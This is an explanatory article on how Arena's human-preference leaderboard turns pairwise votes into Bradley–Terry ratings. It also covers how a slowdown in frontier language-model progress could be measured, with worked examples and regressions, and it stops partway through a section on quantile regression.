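# Is language model progress on human-preference leaderboards slowing down, and how can the rate be measured?

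## How votes become ratings

A human-preference leaderboard ranks language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, by the votes of people who compare two answers without knowing which model wrote each. The best known is Arena, a public website that opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Visitors ask their own questions, and the only measure of an answer is whether someone preferred it to another. An ordinary benchmark instead has fixed questions and an answer key. Developers cite their models' ranks on Arena, and its top score has become a common gauge of progress. Between February and November 2026, the top score for text rose slowly, while several other measures of capability kept improving at their earlier pace. Whether this is a slowdown depends first on what a point on Arena's scale means.

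### From prompt to vote

Arena calls one comparison a battle. A visitor types a prompt, the site sends it to two models from its pool, and the answers appear side by side as Model A and Model B. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the four buttons the visitor can then choose from: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site added the "both are bad" button on 29 April 2023, a few days after it opened. The models' names appear only after the vote, and Arena's *FAQ* confirms that votes cast once the names are known don't affect the ranking.

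A visitor who cannot decide may keep talking to the same two models before voting. After voting, the visitor can continue the conversation with two newly drawn models. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, both new models receive the winning answer as context, so a later vote in a session partly depends on what an earlier model wrote. About 70% of the votes in that dataset, from April to July 2025, were the first of their session. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) describes two filters that exclude votes from the ranking, one for over-represented prompts, which removes around 10% of votes, and another for prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity.

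The first ranking, in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), covered nine models and about 4,700 votes. LMSYS was the research organisation that ran the site. By January 2024 some 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes, a count from the platform's founding paper, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*. The public log that Chen and colleagues analysed held 1.8 million battles by mid-August 2024. On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) stood at 9,241,799 votes and 427 models, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1,527. (Text is one leaderboard among many. For the whole platform, images and video included, Arena (2026) gives a total of more than 82 million votes.)

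The project became a company in April 2025, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. It was still called LMArena when it announced a funding round in January 2026 (LMArena, 2026), and has since shortened its name to Arena.

### What a gap in points means

The ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for experiments with paired comparisons. Each competitor has a single number for its strength, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the difference between their numbers. On the scale that Arena took over from chess, with R for a rating, the formula is

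P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If two models have equal ratings, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. A lead of 400 points makes the odds ten to one, and the 400 in the formula only sets this scale. Chiang and colleagues write the same model with e in place of 10 and without the 400, so one unit on their scale is about 174 points.

| Lead in points | Chance that the higher-rated model wins | Odds |
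|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 1.06 to 1 |
| 25 | 53.6% | 1.15 to 1 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 1.33 to 1 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 1.78 to 1 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 3.16 to 1 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 10 to 1 |

A small rating lead means only a slightly better than even chance of winning. In the November 2026 snapshot, Gemini 4 Carbon led the second model by 7 points, which the formula converts to a 51.0% chance of winning a battle between them. Its 34-point lead over the fifteenth model gave it a 54.9% chance. It should win nearly four battles in five only against much lower-rated models, such as Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model rated 1,305.

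### A fit with three models

Arena infers ratings from the votes by finding the set of ratings that would make those votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Doing this for 427 models takes a computer, but a suitably chosen example with three models can be solved on paper.

Suppose voters compare models A, B and C in pairs, with 150 votes per pair and no ties. A beats B by 105 to 45, B beats C by 105 to 45, and A beats C by 115 to 35. The leads calculated separately from each pair are inconsistent. A 105–45 split implies a lead of 147 points, so adding A's lead over B to B's lead over C puts A 294 points above C. The direct comparison between A and C implies a lead of only 207 points.

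The best compromise is the set of ratings with the highest likelihood. A model with rating R has strength 10^(R/400), and if the strengths of A, B and C are a, b and c, the chance of A beating B is a/(a + b). The slope of the log-likelihood in each rating is proportional to the difference between that model's actual and predicted wins, so the likelihood is highest when the two are equal for every model. The actual totals are 220 wins for A, 150 for B and 80 for C.

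Set b = 1, which is allowed because only ratios matter. B won exactly half of its 300 battles, so

1/(1 + a) + 1/(1 + c) = 1

and multiplying out leaves ac = 1, or c = 1/a. For A the condition is

a/(1 + a) + a²/(1 + a²) = 220/150

and a = 2 solves it, since 2/3 + 4/5 = 22/15. The strengths are therefore 2, 1 and 1/2. A ratio of two is worth 400 × log₁₀ 2, about 120 points, so if B stands at 1,000, A comes out at 1,120 and C at 880.

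| Pair | Actual votes | Lead from this pair alone | Lead after the fit | Votes the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 105–45 | 147 | 120 | 100–50 |
| B and C | 105–45 | 147 | 120 | 100–50 |
| A and C | 115–35 | 207 | 241 | 120–30 |

The fitted ratings do not match any of the three results exactly, because a single number per model cannot capture every pattern in the votes. For example, C might suit the people who dislike A. The ratings are the closest match possible with one number per model.

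The best-fitting ratings also depend on how often each pair of models meets. If A and C had met 1,500 times with the same percentages, an unweighted fit would have put A about 212 points above C instead of 241. Arena gives new and leading models extra battles, so Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that its pair was drawn. This yields the ratings that an even draw would have produced. Arena still applies this correction under its evaluation policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), and lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes.

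### Why Arena dropped Elo updates

People often call these numbers Elo scores, and until December 2023 they were. The Elo system, which chess federations use, adjusts two ratings after every game:

new R_A = old R_A + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result comes from the formula above, and K sets how far one battle can move a rating. Suppose two models both start at 1,000 and K = 32. If A wins the first battle, A rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. If B wins the second, it gains slightly more than it lost, because its win was less expected. A ends at 998.5 and B at 1,001.5, so B is ahead only because its win came second.

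That suits chess, where players improve and recent games should count for more, but a language model with fixed weights does not improve. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update of December 2023 gives two main reasons for the change: models are static, and one organisation holds the full record of battles and can fit them all at once. LMSYS had tried to reduce the order effect by shuffling the votes 1,000 times and averaging, which gave stable scores but error margins that were too wide. A Bradley–Terry fit ignores the order of votes, so it rates both models equally in the example of one win each.

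The rating method assumes that a model stays the same for as long as people vote on it. But companies do change hosted models without renaming them, so LMSYS began to list dated versions separately. It found a 49-point gap between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 that it had previously counted as one model. The March 2023 version was rated 1,201 and the June version 1,152. LMSYS did not establish whether users really preferred the older version or whether the voters and their prompts had changed in between.

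### Ties and "both are bad"

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't allow for draws, so LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss for each side. The platform's original public code also treats "both are bad" votes as ties. The example in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's later release of the ranking code, is consistent with this, since it doesn't remove "both bad" votes before fitting the model.

Counting a tie as half a win for each model draws their ratings together. If A beats B by 105 votes to 45, A leads by 147 rating points. Adding 50 ties makes the score 130 to 70 and reduces the lead to 108 points. The percentages in the table of leads include half the ties as wins, so the stronger model's share of decisive votes (those that name a winner) is usually somewhat higher.

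The share of such votes can change even when the models don't, and this can distort a trend. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of unchanged models and found that "both are bad" votes became more frequent. In the fourteen pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, their share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Over 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. If that share is 70% and ordinary ties are ignored, the fitted lead is 122 points when 15.5% of votes are "both are bad" and 110 points when 23.3% are. The lead shrinks by 12 points even though voters who pick a winner favor the stronger model as often as before. This calculation is a simplification, and the mix of votes has also shifted in the other direction. Since May 2026 Arena has also counted battles inside ordinary one-model chats, and those votes are all decisive.

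### The anchor

Adding 500 to every rating leaves each difference R_B − R_A unchanged, and so each predicted probability too. Ratings of 1,120, 1,000 and 880 therefore fit the votes exactly as well as 1,620, 1,500 and 1,380. Because the votes don't determine the position of the scale, Arena sets the rating of one model, called the anchor, by convention. In LMArena's charts of ratings over time, the anchor is Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, and its rating is held at 1,114 in every recalculation.

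Ratings from different dates cannot be subtracted unless they share a common anchor. Vicuna-13B led the first list, in May 2023, with 1,169 on a scale where the nine models averaged about 1,000. Gemini 4 Carbon now has 1,527, but the 358-point difference does not measure how much the frontier (the best-rated model at a given date) has gained since then. Vicuna-13B is still on the list, in 393rd place.

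An anchor doesn't make the scale absolute either. If later voters like the answers of Mixtral, the anchor, a little better relative to other models' answers, its rating stays at 1,114 and all the other ratings fall. This doesn't distort the gaps between models within one snapshot (the leaderboard as computed on a single day), because they all come from the same fit.

### What the confidence interval covers

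Arena gives each rating with a 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for chance variation in the votes. If the same population of voters voted again many times on the same models, with the same kinds of prompts, and Arena computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the rating that an unlimited number of such votes would give. Chiang and colleagues tested this on simulated votes, where they knew the true values, and the intervals contained those values about as often as they should. On a list of 427 models, about 21 intervals should still miss the true value.

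The width of the interval depends mostly on the number of votes. For a model compared with one equally strong opponent whose rating is known, the margin is roughly 680 points divided by the square root of the number of decisive votes, or about ±22 points after 1,000 votes and ±7 after 10,000. LMArena's example with Arena-Rank shows margins of similar size. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1,124 with an interval from 1,118 to 1,131, while an earlier preview of the same model, which had fewer votes, has a rating of 1,098 with an interval from 1,082 to 1,114. (The example has no anchor, so its rating levels do not match the public list.) Even the narrower interval spans 13 points, which is not negligible next to the 34 points between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. Arena also uses the intervals to calculate a "rank spread", the best and worst place a model could hold given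 its own interval and those of the other models.

Chiang and colleagues chose a type of standard error that remains valid when the Bradley–Terry formula is only approximately true, as in the three-model example, where the formula could not reproduce the votes. The interval then describes the uncertainty in the best-fitting rating, but the formula may still predict the votes for a particular pair poorly.

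Unrepresentative voters are a more important problem, because a second sample from the same pool would be unrepresentative in the same way. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. They took a random sample of 160 battles between OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and either of two weaker models, and had graduate students at Berkeley judge the answers again as experts. The students judged blind and could check facts with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%, which the paper takes as a sign of decent quality. But against Meta's Llama 2 13B, GPT-4 Turbo won 81.2% of the time with Arena's users and 89.4% and 86.9% with two of the experts. Those win rates convert to leads of about 254 points for the users and 370 and 329 for the experts. The sample is small and the exact figures deserve little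 trust, but a gap of this kind would not shrink with more votes, which only narrow the interval around the users' figure.

The interval also doesn't account for changes in voters or prompts between two dates, or for the upward error from picking the highest of many noisy scores. Both affect a trend in the top rating. The quarterly gain also includes error from each of the two ratings it compares.

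### Style control

People tend to prefer long, neatly formatted answers, and a model can gain votes that way without being more correct or more useful. Style control is an adjustment that estimates how much length and formatting sway the voters and takes that part out of the ratings. LMSYS introduced it in August 2024, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The regression behind it, as set out by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, is the Bradley–Terry fit with a few extra terms:

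P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B + S)/400)), where S = g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄

Each z measures how much the two answers in a battle differ in one feature: length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or the number of headers, bold passages or lists. Each g is that feature's weight in points, which the fit estimates together with the ratings. For length, z is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. A 40-token answer against a 20-token one then scores 0.33, while 520 tokens against 500 scores only 0.02, which matches how different each pair looks to a reader.

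The fit can separate style from strength because the same two models meet on many prompts, and the difference in length between their answers varies. If A wins more often when its answer is much longer, the length term accounts for that advantage. In an invented example, A beats B in 60% of battles, a lead of 70 points, and A's answers are always about twice as long. If other battles show that double length is worth 40 points, A keeps a lead of 30, and the fit predicts that A would win 54% of the time if both wrote at equal length. The table of leads applies to style-controlled ratings only when the answers are equal in style.

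In the first results, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, small models from OpenAI and xAI, fell below most frontier models, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had the largest effect, and formatting had a much smaller one. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone to the list of features. In May 2026, Arena used the same method to correct for a bias towards the answer on the left in battles that begin inside ordinary chats, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

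Li and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in style control, which is that answer lengths were not randomly assigned. An answer to a hard question may be long because it sets out the reasoning, and that reasoning may make it correct. The regression then attributes part of a real improvement to style. If newer models are better partly because they write out more reasoning, a style-controlled series of ratings will understate their gains, while an uncontrolled series will count padding as progress.

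## What a slowdown means on a relative scale

Arena's top rating can rise slowly without slowing down. A slowdown means that the gains are shrinking, so identifying one requires comparing at least two gains.

### Level, rate and change of rate

The level of the frontier series is the top rating at a given date. Its rate is the gain over a fixed period, such as a quarter. If F(t) is the level at the end of quarter t, the quarterly gain is

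g(t) = F(t) − F(t − 1)

and the change of rate is the difference between two successive gains:

g(t) − g(t − 1) = F(t) − 2F(t − 1) + F(t − 2)

A series is decelerating as long as this difference is negative. Three invented series show that deceleration has little to do with a series' level or the size of its gains.

| Frontier at the end of four quarters | Gains | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400, 1,430, 1,450, 1,460 | 30, 20, 10 | Decelerating, with a new record every quarter |
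| 1,400, 1,410, 1,420, 1,430 | 10, 10, 10 | Slow but steady |
| 1,400, 1,405, 1,415, 1,430 | 5, 10, 15 | Slow at first, and accelerating |

In a frontier series taken from one snapshot, the lowest possible gain is zero, because an old model remains the best until a new one passes it.

A change in the rate is also harder to measure than the rate itself, because it depends on three ratings and counts the middle one twice. If each rating has an independent margin of ±7 points, the margin is about ±10 for a gain and ±17 for the difference between two gains. The deceleration in the first row of the table, 10 points a quarter, would be too small to distinguish from noise.

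### Steady in points, slowing in wins

Suppose a company's models gain 100 points a year, and a rival model that never changes starts level with them.

| Year | Lead in points | Win rate against the rival | Rise in win rate | Odds of winning | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 100 | 64% | 14 | 1.78 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 12 | 3.16 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 300 | 85% | 9 | 5.62 | 2.46 |
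| 4 | 400 | 91% | 6 | 10.00 | 4.38 |

The three columns describe the same models, but progress is steady in points, slows in win rate and accelerates in odds. Gains in win rate must eventually slow because the rate cannot pass 100%. Their pattern also depends on the rival. Against a model that starts 400 points ahead, the same company's successive models would win 9, 15, 24, 36 and 50% of battles, which looks like acceleration.

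Arena's own conventions don't distort comparisons between gains. The choice of anchor doesn't affect the gains, and replacing the 400 in the formula with 200 would halve every gain, leaving the ratio between any two unchanged. Measurement theorists call a scale with this property an interval scale. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), a paper on how to score search engines, gives temperature as the standard example, since two equal rises in Celsius are also equal in Fahrenheit.

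### Equal steps in what?

Predicted win rates depend only on the difference between two ratings, so if the top rating rises 100 points every year, each year's best model is predicted to beat the previous year's best at the same rate. This is a good reason to measure progress in points. But a 100-point gap at the bottom of the list need not match a 100-point gap at the top in correct answers, hours of work saved or money spent on training.

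Tracking one of those quantities would require converting the ratings with a function that keeps their order but stretches some parts of the scale more than others. Suppose the frontier gains 100 points in one year and 50 in the next. If a point in the upper range represents twice as much of the quantity as a point in the lower range, the two gains are equal, and if it represents three times as much, progress has accelerated. Some function like this can turn any series that keeps rising into a straight line, so rescaling can remove any slowdown. The case for a slowdown therefore depends on how much stretching it would take to remove it, and on whether there is an independent reason to think that much stretching is correct.

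Researchers on school testing have argued about this for longer, because pupils' measured growth often shrinks in the higher grades. Dadey and Briggs (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments*, call the pattern "score deceleration". The findings on how far it depends on the scale are mixed:

- Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, applied plausible order-preserving conversions to reading scores. In one dataset the gap had appeared to grow during the first school years, and the conversions reversed that growth. In another they greatly reduced it.
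- *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* built eight scales from the same Colorado reading tests. The growth patterns depended on how far each scale stretched or compressed the results, but growth decelerated on all eight.
- Student, Briggs and Davis (2025), in *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*, linked the maths scores of neighbouring grades through questions that both had answered. Growth looked much larger with questions from the upper grade than with questions from the lower one.

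The Colorado result suggests that the direction of a slowdown can be robust even when its size is not. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), a paper on wellbeing surveys, recommends that analysts routinely report whether a result still holds under order-preserving conversions. It would be sensible to do the same for a claimed slowdown on Arena.

Comparing companies can help show whether an apparent slowdown comes from the rating scale or from progress itself. If the scale is compressed above some rating, each company's models should appear to slow as they pass that rating, the leader's first and the followers' later. If progress itself has slowed, they should all slow at about the same date. The test is weak when the leading companies are only a few points apart, because their models then pass any given rating at nearly the same time.

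### Crowding, narrow gaps and long reigns

The best rating on a leaderboard can keep rising at the same rate while more models crowd near the top. Suppose it rises by 15 points every quarter for two years, while the number of models within 30 points of it grows from three to twelve. Users have more good models to choose from, but progress at the top has not slowed. Crowding can also shrink the gain per release. If five models set records each quarter instead of two, the average gain per record falls from 7.5 points to 3, even though the best rating still rises by 15 points a quarter.

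The gap between first and tenth place depends on the followers as much as on the leader. If the leader goes from 1,500 to 1,560 in a year and tenth place goes from 1,440 to 1,530, the gap halves from 60 points to 30, even if the leader also gained 60 points the year before. If both had stopped improving instead, the gap would have stayed at 60 points.

A leader may stay in first place longer simply because companies release models less often. Raising the top score by 10 points every two months or by 30 points every six months adds 60 points a year either way. Which model leads can also be close to chance. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing a few votes can change the top rankings. If a few votes could have ended a model's time in first place, the length of that time is poor evidence about the rate of progress.

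One company can also stall while a rival overtakes it and the frontier keeps advancing. *Arena AI Model ELO History*, a public chart updated daily from Arena's data, shows such cases by plotting a curve for each company's highest-rated flagship model. The chart's maker treats a fall between releases as a sign that the company has degraded its model, but on a relative scale a change in the voters or their prompts could also cause the fall.

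### Three definitions of the frontier

The frontier could mean the single best model, the average of the top ten, or the best model from each company. In the following invented case, three companies hold all of the top ten places, and each definition gives a different answer.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model of company X | 1,500 | 1,560 | 1,580 | 60 | 20 |
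| Best model of company Y | 1,460 | 1,500 | 1,570 | 40 | 70 |
| Best model of company Z | 1,450 | 1,470 | 1,563 | 20 | 93 |
| Average of the other seven in the top ten | 1,430 | 1,480 | 1,521 | 50 | 41 |
| **Single best model** | 1,500 | 1,560 | 1,580 | 60 | 20 |
| **Average of the top ten** | 1,442 | 1,489 | 1,536 | 47 | 47 |
| **Average of the companies' best models** | 1,470 | 1,510 | 1,571 | 40 | 61 |

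The top model's rating is rising much more slowly than before, while the top ten models' ratings are rising steadily and those of the companies' best models, taken together, are rising at an increasing rate. Company X's progress has slowed, and Y and Z have nearly caught up with it.

The single best model is the right definition for measuring whether the best available model is improving more slowly, but it follows one company at a time, and often one release. The average of the top ten is less sensitive to a single rating, but it depends on how many versions of a model each company lists. Replacing three models at 1,440 with three near-copies of a 1,560 model would raise the average by 36 points without any progress. Taking one model per company removes the copies but requires deciding which companies count. A newcomer whose best model is rated 1,400 would pull the year-1 average down from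 1,510 to about 1,483. Separate curves for each company avoid that problem and show whether a slowdown at the top is general or limited to X.

### When preferences run in a circle

All of these definitions assume that gains add up from one generation to the next, but gains may not add up this way. Voters' collective preferences can be non-transitive, meaning that the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points to Condorcet's paradox, in which just three people can produce such a cycle even though each has a consistent ranking.

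Suppose three models called Old, Middle and New come out in successive years. One voter ranks them New, Middle, Old, another ranks them Middle, Old, New, and a third ranks them Old, New, Middle. Middle beats Old by two votes to one, and New beats Middle by two votes to one. Each of those wins is worth about 120 points, so New seems to be 241 points better than Old. Yet in a direct comparison Old beats New, also by two to one. As in the earlier three-model fit, the result depends on how often each pair meets:

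| How often the pairs meet | New's fitted lead over Old |
|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | 0 |
| Neighbouring generations ten times as often as Old and New | 179 |
| Neighbouring generations only | 241 |

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that whenever the pairwise leads do not add up, at least two schedules of matches give the same players different final ratings. If the matches form a single chain, the rating lead of the player at one end over the player at the other is the sum of the leads between neighbors.

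Chiang and colleagues deliberately concentrated Arena's votes on pairs of models of similar strength. Their weighting corrects for pairs that were rarely compared, but it cannot make up for missing votes on pairs that were never compared. If a model from 2023 and one from 2026 were never online at the same time, their ratings are connected only through the models in between.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives the exact condition for a single rating per player to reproduce every win rate. For any three players, the logarithms of the odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A must sum to zero. Rock, paper and scissors violate this condition because each beats one of the others and loses to the other, so all three get the same rating. In the paper's real example, from the board game Go, one version of the program AlphaGo beat a second version in 70%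 of games, the second version beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version in 60%. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

A single rating can wrongly predict who beats whom even when the players' wins don't form a circle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes three such players: A narrowly beats both of the others, while B loses to A but beats C easily. Suppose A beats B and C 55% of the time each, and B beats C 95% of the time. With even pairings, A wins 55% of its games and B wins 70%, so B gets the higher rating. A model could therefore take first place on Arena by beating weak models more often than the previous leader did, even if it narrowly loses to that leader.

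It is uncertain how much this affects Arena in practice. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) reports a circle in Arena's votes on image understanding, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Another circle, among image generators, has win rates of 52, 52 and 51%. Distinguishing 51% from 50% takes roughly 10,000 votes, so chance could easily produce such a circle. The paper reports no circle among five text models, but the margins did not add together. Llama 4 Maverick beat DeepSeek R1 and R1 beat DeepSeek V3, yet Maverick's margin over V3 was smaller than at least one of the other two.

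The largest test is more reassuring. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, analysed about 1.5 million Arena battles between 129 models and rejected the Bradley–Terry model at p = 0.001. But when they predicted each battle from the earlier ones, ordinary Elo had an average error of 0.6607, against 0.6611 for a system that can represent circles and 0.6619 for one that tracks every pair separately. Lower is better, and guessing 50% every time would score 0.693. So the departures from Bradley–Terry are real but probably small for the battles that take place. Most of those battles are between similar models, so the result is much weaker evidence about models several generations apart.

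Balduzzi and colleagues proposed replacing Elo with Nash averaging, which scores each player against an optimal mix of all the players and is unaffected by duplicates. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) developed a related method for language models, because redundant data can bias Elo ratings based on users' prompts. However, Nash averaging can't measure a rate. Every player in the optimal mix scores exactly zero against it, so the top score would be zero every quarter.

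Non-transitivity is less damaging to a claim of slowdown than to an estimate of total progress. If every link in the chain overstates progress by the same proportion, the total gain from 2023 to 2026 is too large, but the ratio of later gains to earlier ones is still correct. The comparison fails only if the proportion changes, for example because newer models gain more by suiting different tastes and less by being better for everyone. Direct battles between new models and one old model would avoid the chain, but win rates change little as they approach 100%. A 500-point lead predicts a 95% win rate and a 600-point lead predicts 97%, so a 100-point gain would add only about two wins per hundred battles.

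## Estimating the gain per quarter

A quarterly gain is the difference between two ratings divided by the number of quarters between them, but the ratings and dates can be chosen in several defensible ways. A good test case is the period from March 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took first place, to February 2025, when xAI released a preview of Grok 3. The top score rose by about 150 points in that time.

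### Published top scores at two dates

The simplest method subtracts an old headline score from a new one. In late March 2024, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking*, Claude 3 Opus led with 1,253 points from 33,250 votes. A copy of the leaderboard from March 2025 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, has the Grok 3 preview first with 1,404. From 26 March 2024 to the preview's release on 24 February 2025 is 335 days, or 3.67 quarters, so the gain is

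(1,404 − 1,253) / 3.67 = 41 points a quarter

This method assumes that the scale did not shift between the two dates and that each score was accurate when published. Three other scores from the same year show how the second assumption can fail. They come from Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (August 2024), Klu's *What is the LMSYS Chatbot Arena Leaderboard?* (September), and Neowin's *Google's latest experimental Gemini model beats OpenAI's GPT-4o model* (November).

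| When | Leader | Published score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 1,253 | 33,250 |
| Mid-August 2024 | ChatGPT-4o, 8 August version | 1,314 | not given |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 1,355 | 2,991 |
| Mid-November 2024 | Gemini-Exp-1114 | 1,344 | over 6,000 |
| March 2025 | Grok 3 preview | 1,404 | 9,871 |

Between September and November the top score fell by 11 points, although no higher-rated model had left the list. OpenAI's o1-preview had entered with few votes and a wide margin of error (+12/−11), and its rating dropped as more votes came in. By March 2025 it had 33,186 votes and a rating of 1,335. The scores published at the time would therefore have overstated the frontier's gain in the quarter to September by about 20 points. New leaders are especially prone to such falls because of selection bias, the upward error from reporting the highest of several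 noisy scores.

The other assumption held well in this period. The three models at the top of the March 2024 list were still on the list a year later, and their ratings had fallen by 6, 1 and 3 points. The published gain therefore splits into two parts:

published gain = gap between the two leaders today + change in the old leader's rating

151 = (1,404 − 1,247) + (1,247 − 1,253) = 157 − 6

If the second part is large, either the scale has moved or one of the scores was wrong, so the published difference doesn't measure progress.

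The best source for published scores is Arena's public dataset, which contains the full history of its leaderboards. Two of its 14 subsets cover text, one with style control and one without. Each subset has a "latest" part with the current list and a "full" part with every earlier one, and each row has a category and a publication date. To build a series, an analyst takes the highest rating at each date, using the same text subset and category throughout. Switching text subsets partway would add a false jump. It could also change the leader, since the March 2025 copy has Grok 3 first without style control and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 first with it.

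Arena plots the average score of the top five text models, which rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 just under three years later, or a little over 40 points a quarter. The scores come from lists published at different times, so this gain includes any shift in the rating scale over that period.

The dataset also allows a chained estimate. Each time a new model takes the lead, the analyst subtracts the old leader's rating from the new leader's in the same snapshot, then adds up these differences. This removes the effect of shifts in the rating scale but not of lucky scores. On Klu's list, o1-preview was 20 points above the next model in September 2024. A chained estimate would have added those 20 points and never removed them, because every later change of leader adds another positive difference.

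### One snapshot, with release dates

A better method takes all the ratings from a single snapshot and uses release dates to work out which model was the best at each point in the past. The user mathewhe, in *LMSYS Chatbot Arena ELO Scores*, kept dated copies of the leaderboard, which makes this possible for old snapshots too. These are the models in the March 2025 copy that beat everything released before them, from late 2023 on, with Grok 3 counted once:

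| Model | Released | Rating in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-preview | 6 November 2023 | 1,250 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 1,256 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 1,285 |
| Grok-2 | 13 August 2024 | 1,288 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 1,335 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 1,351 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 1,360 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 21 January 2025 | 1,382 |
| Grok 3 preview | 24 February 2025 | 1,404 |

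Claude 3 Opus is missing because further votes moved it out of first place. It led the published list in March 2024 by 2 points, but a year later its score was 1,247, 3 points below an OpenAI model from November 2023. The frontier on 26 March 2024 was therefore 1,250, and the gain from then to February 2025 is 154 points, or 42 a quarter.

That figure depends heavily on the start date. The frontier was already at 1,250 on 24 February 2024, so the gain over the full year to 24 February 2025 is also 154 points, or 38 a quarter. Counting from the day the 1,250 model came out gives 30 a quarter. A window that starts long after one record was set and ends on the day of a later one overstates the rate, because it leaves out most of the wait after the first record and all of the wait after the last.

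Single-quarter gains are even less stable. If the quarters end on the 24th of May, August, November and February, the gains are 35, 3, 47 and 69 points. If they end a month later, the gains are 35, 50, 16 and 53.

The gain of 3 points is also partly due to the March 2025 copy of the ranking leaving out OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o version of August 2024, which led the published ranking with 1,314. Putting it back at that score would change the gains of those two quarters from 3 and 47 to 29 and 21. Gemini-Exp-1114, the leader in mid-November, is missing too. A frontier reconstructed from a snapshot includes only the models still listed, and companies often withdraw experimental versions within months. Missing leaders make progress look slower in one quarter and faster in the next, but they don't affect the total gain as long as the leaders at the start and end of the period are present.

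### Lines through many models

A regression uses every record between the two ends instead of only the outer ones. The model is

rating = a + b × release date + error

and b, converted to quarters, is the estimated gain. For the eight records from GPT-4 Turbo to Grok 3, least squares gives 37 points a quarter, with a conventional 95% interval from 27 to 48. Adding the November 2023 record lowers the estimate to 30.

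The interval is too narrow because it assumes that the errors are independent. Each record must exceed the previous one, so a model far above the line forces later records to be high as well. The regression also weights every record equally, regardless of how long it stood. DeepSeek-R1, which led for one day, counts as much as GPT-4o, which led for three months.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses such a line to predict ratings from release dates, then predicts benchmark scores from those ratings. The blog post *What is LMArena actually measuring* gives the slope as 159.42 points a year, or about 40 a quarter. Its line predicted a rating of 1,406 for OpenAI's GPT-5, but two versions of the model were rated 1,430 and 1,442. The post suggests that ratings had begun to rise faster than expected, possibly because models had become more persuasive or because Arena's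 method had changed.

The March 2025 snapshot casts doubt on an acceleration. The same formula gives about 1,179 for Claude 3 Opus and 1,335 for Grok 3, both roughly 70 points too low. The slope fits the period well, but the line was already too low before GPT-5 came out, so a model scoring above it isn't evidence of faster progress. Ratings on two lists can also differ because the scale has moved, so using a line fitted to one list to judge another requires checking models that appear on both.

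Quantile regression can include models that never held the record. Ordinary regression finds a line through the middle of the data, while a 90% quantile regression finds a line with about 90% of the models below it. It does this by making each point of distance above the line cost nine times as much as each point below:

cost = 0.9 × distance if the model is above the line, 0.1 × distance if it is below

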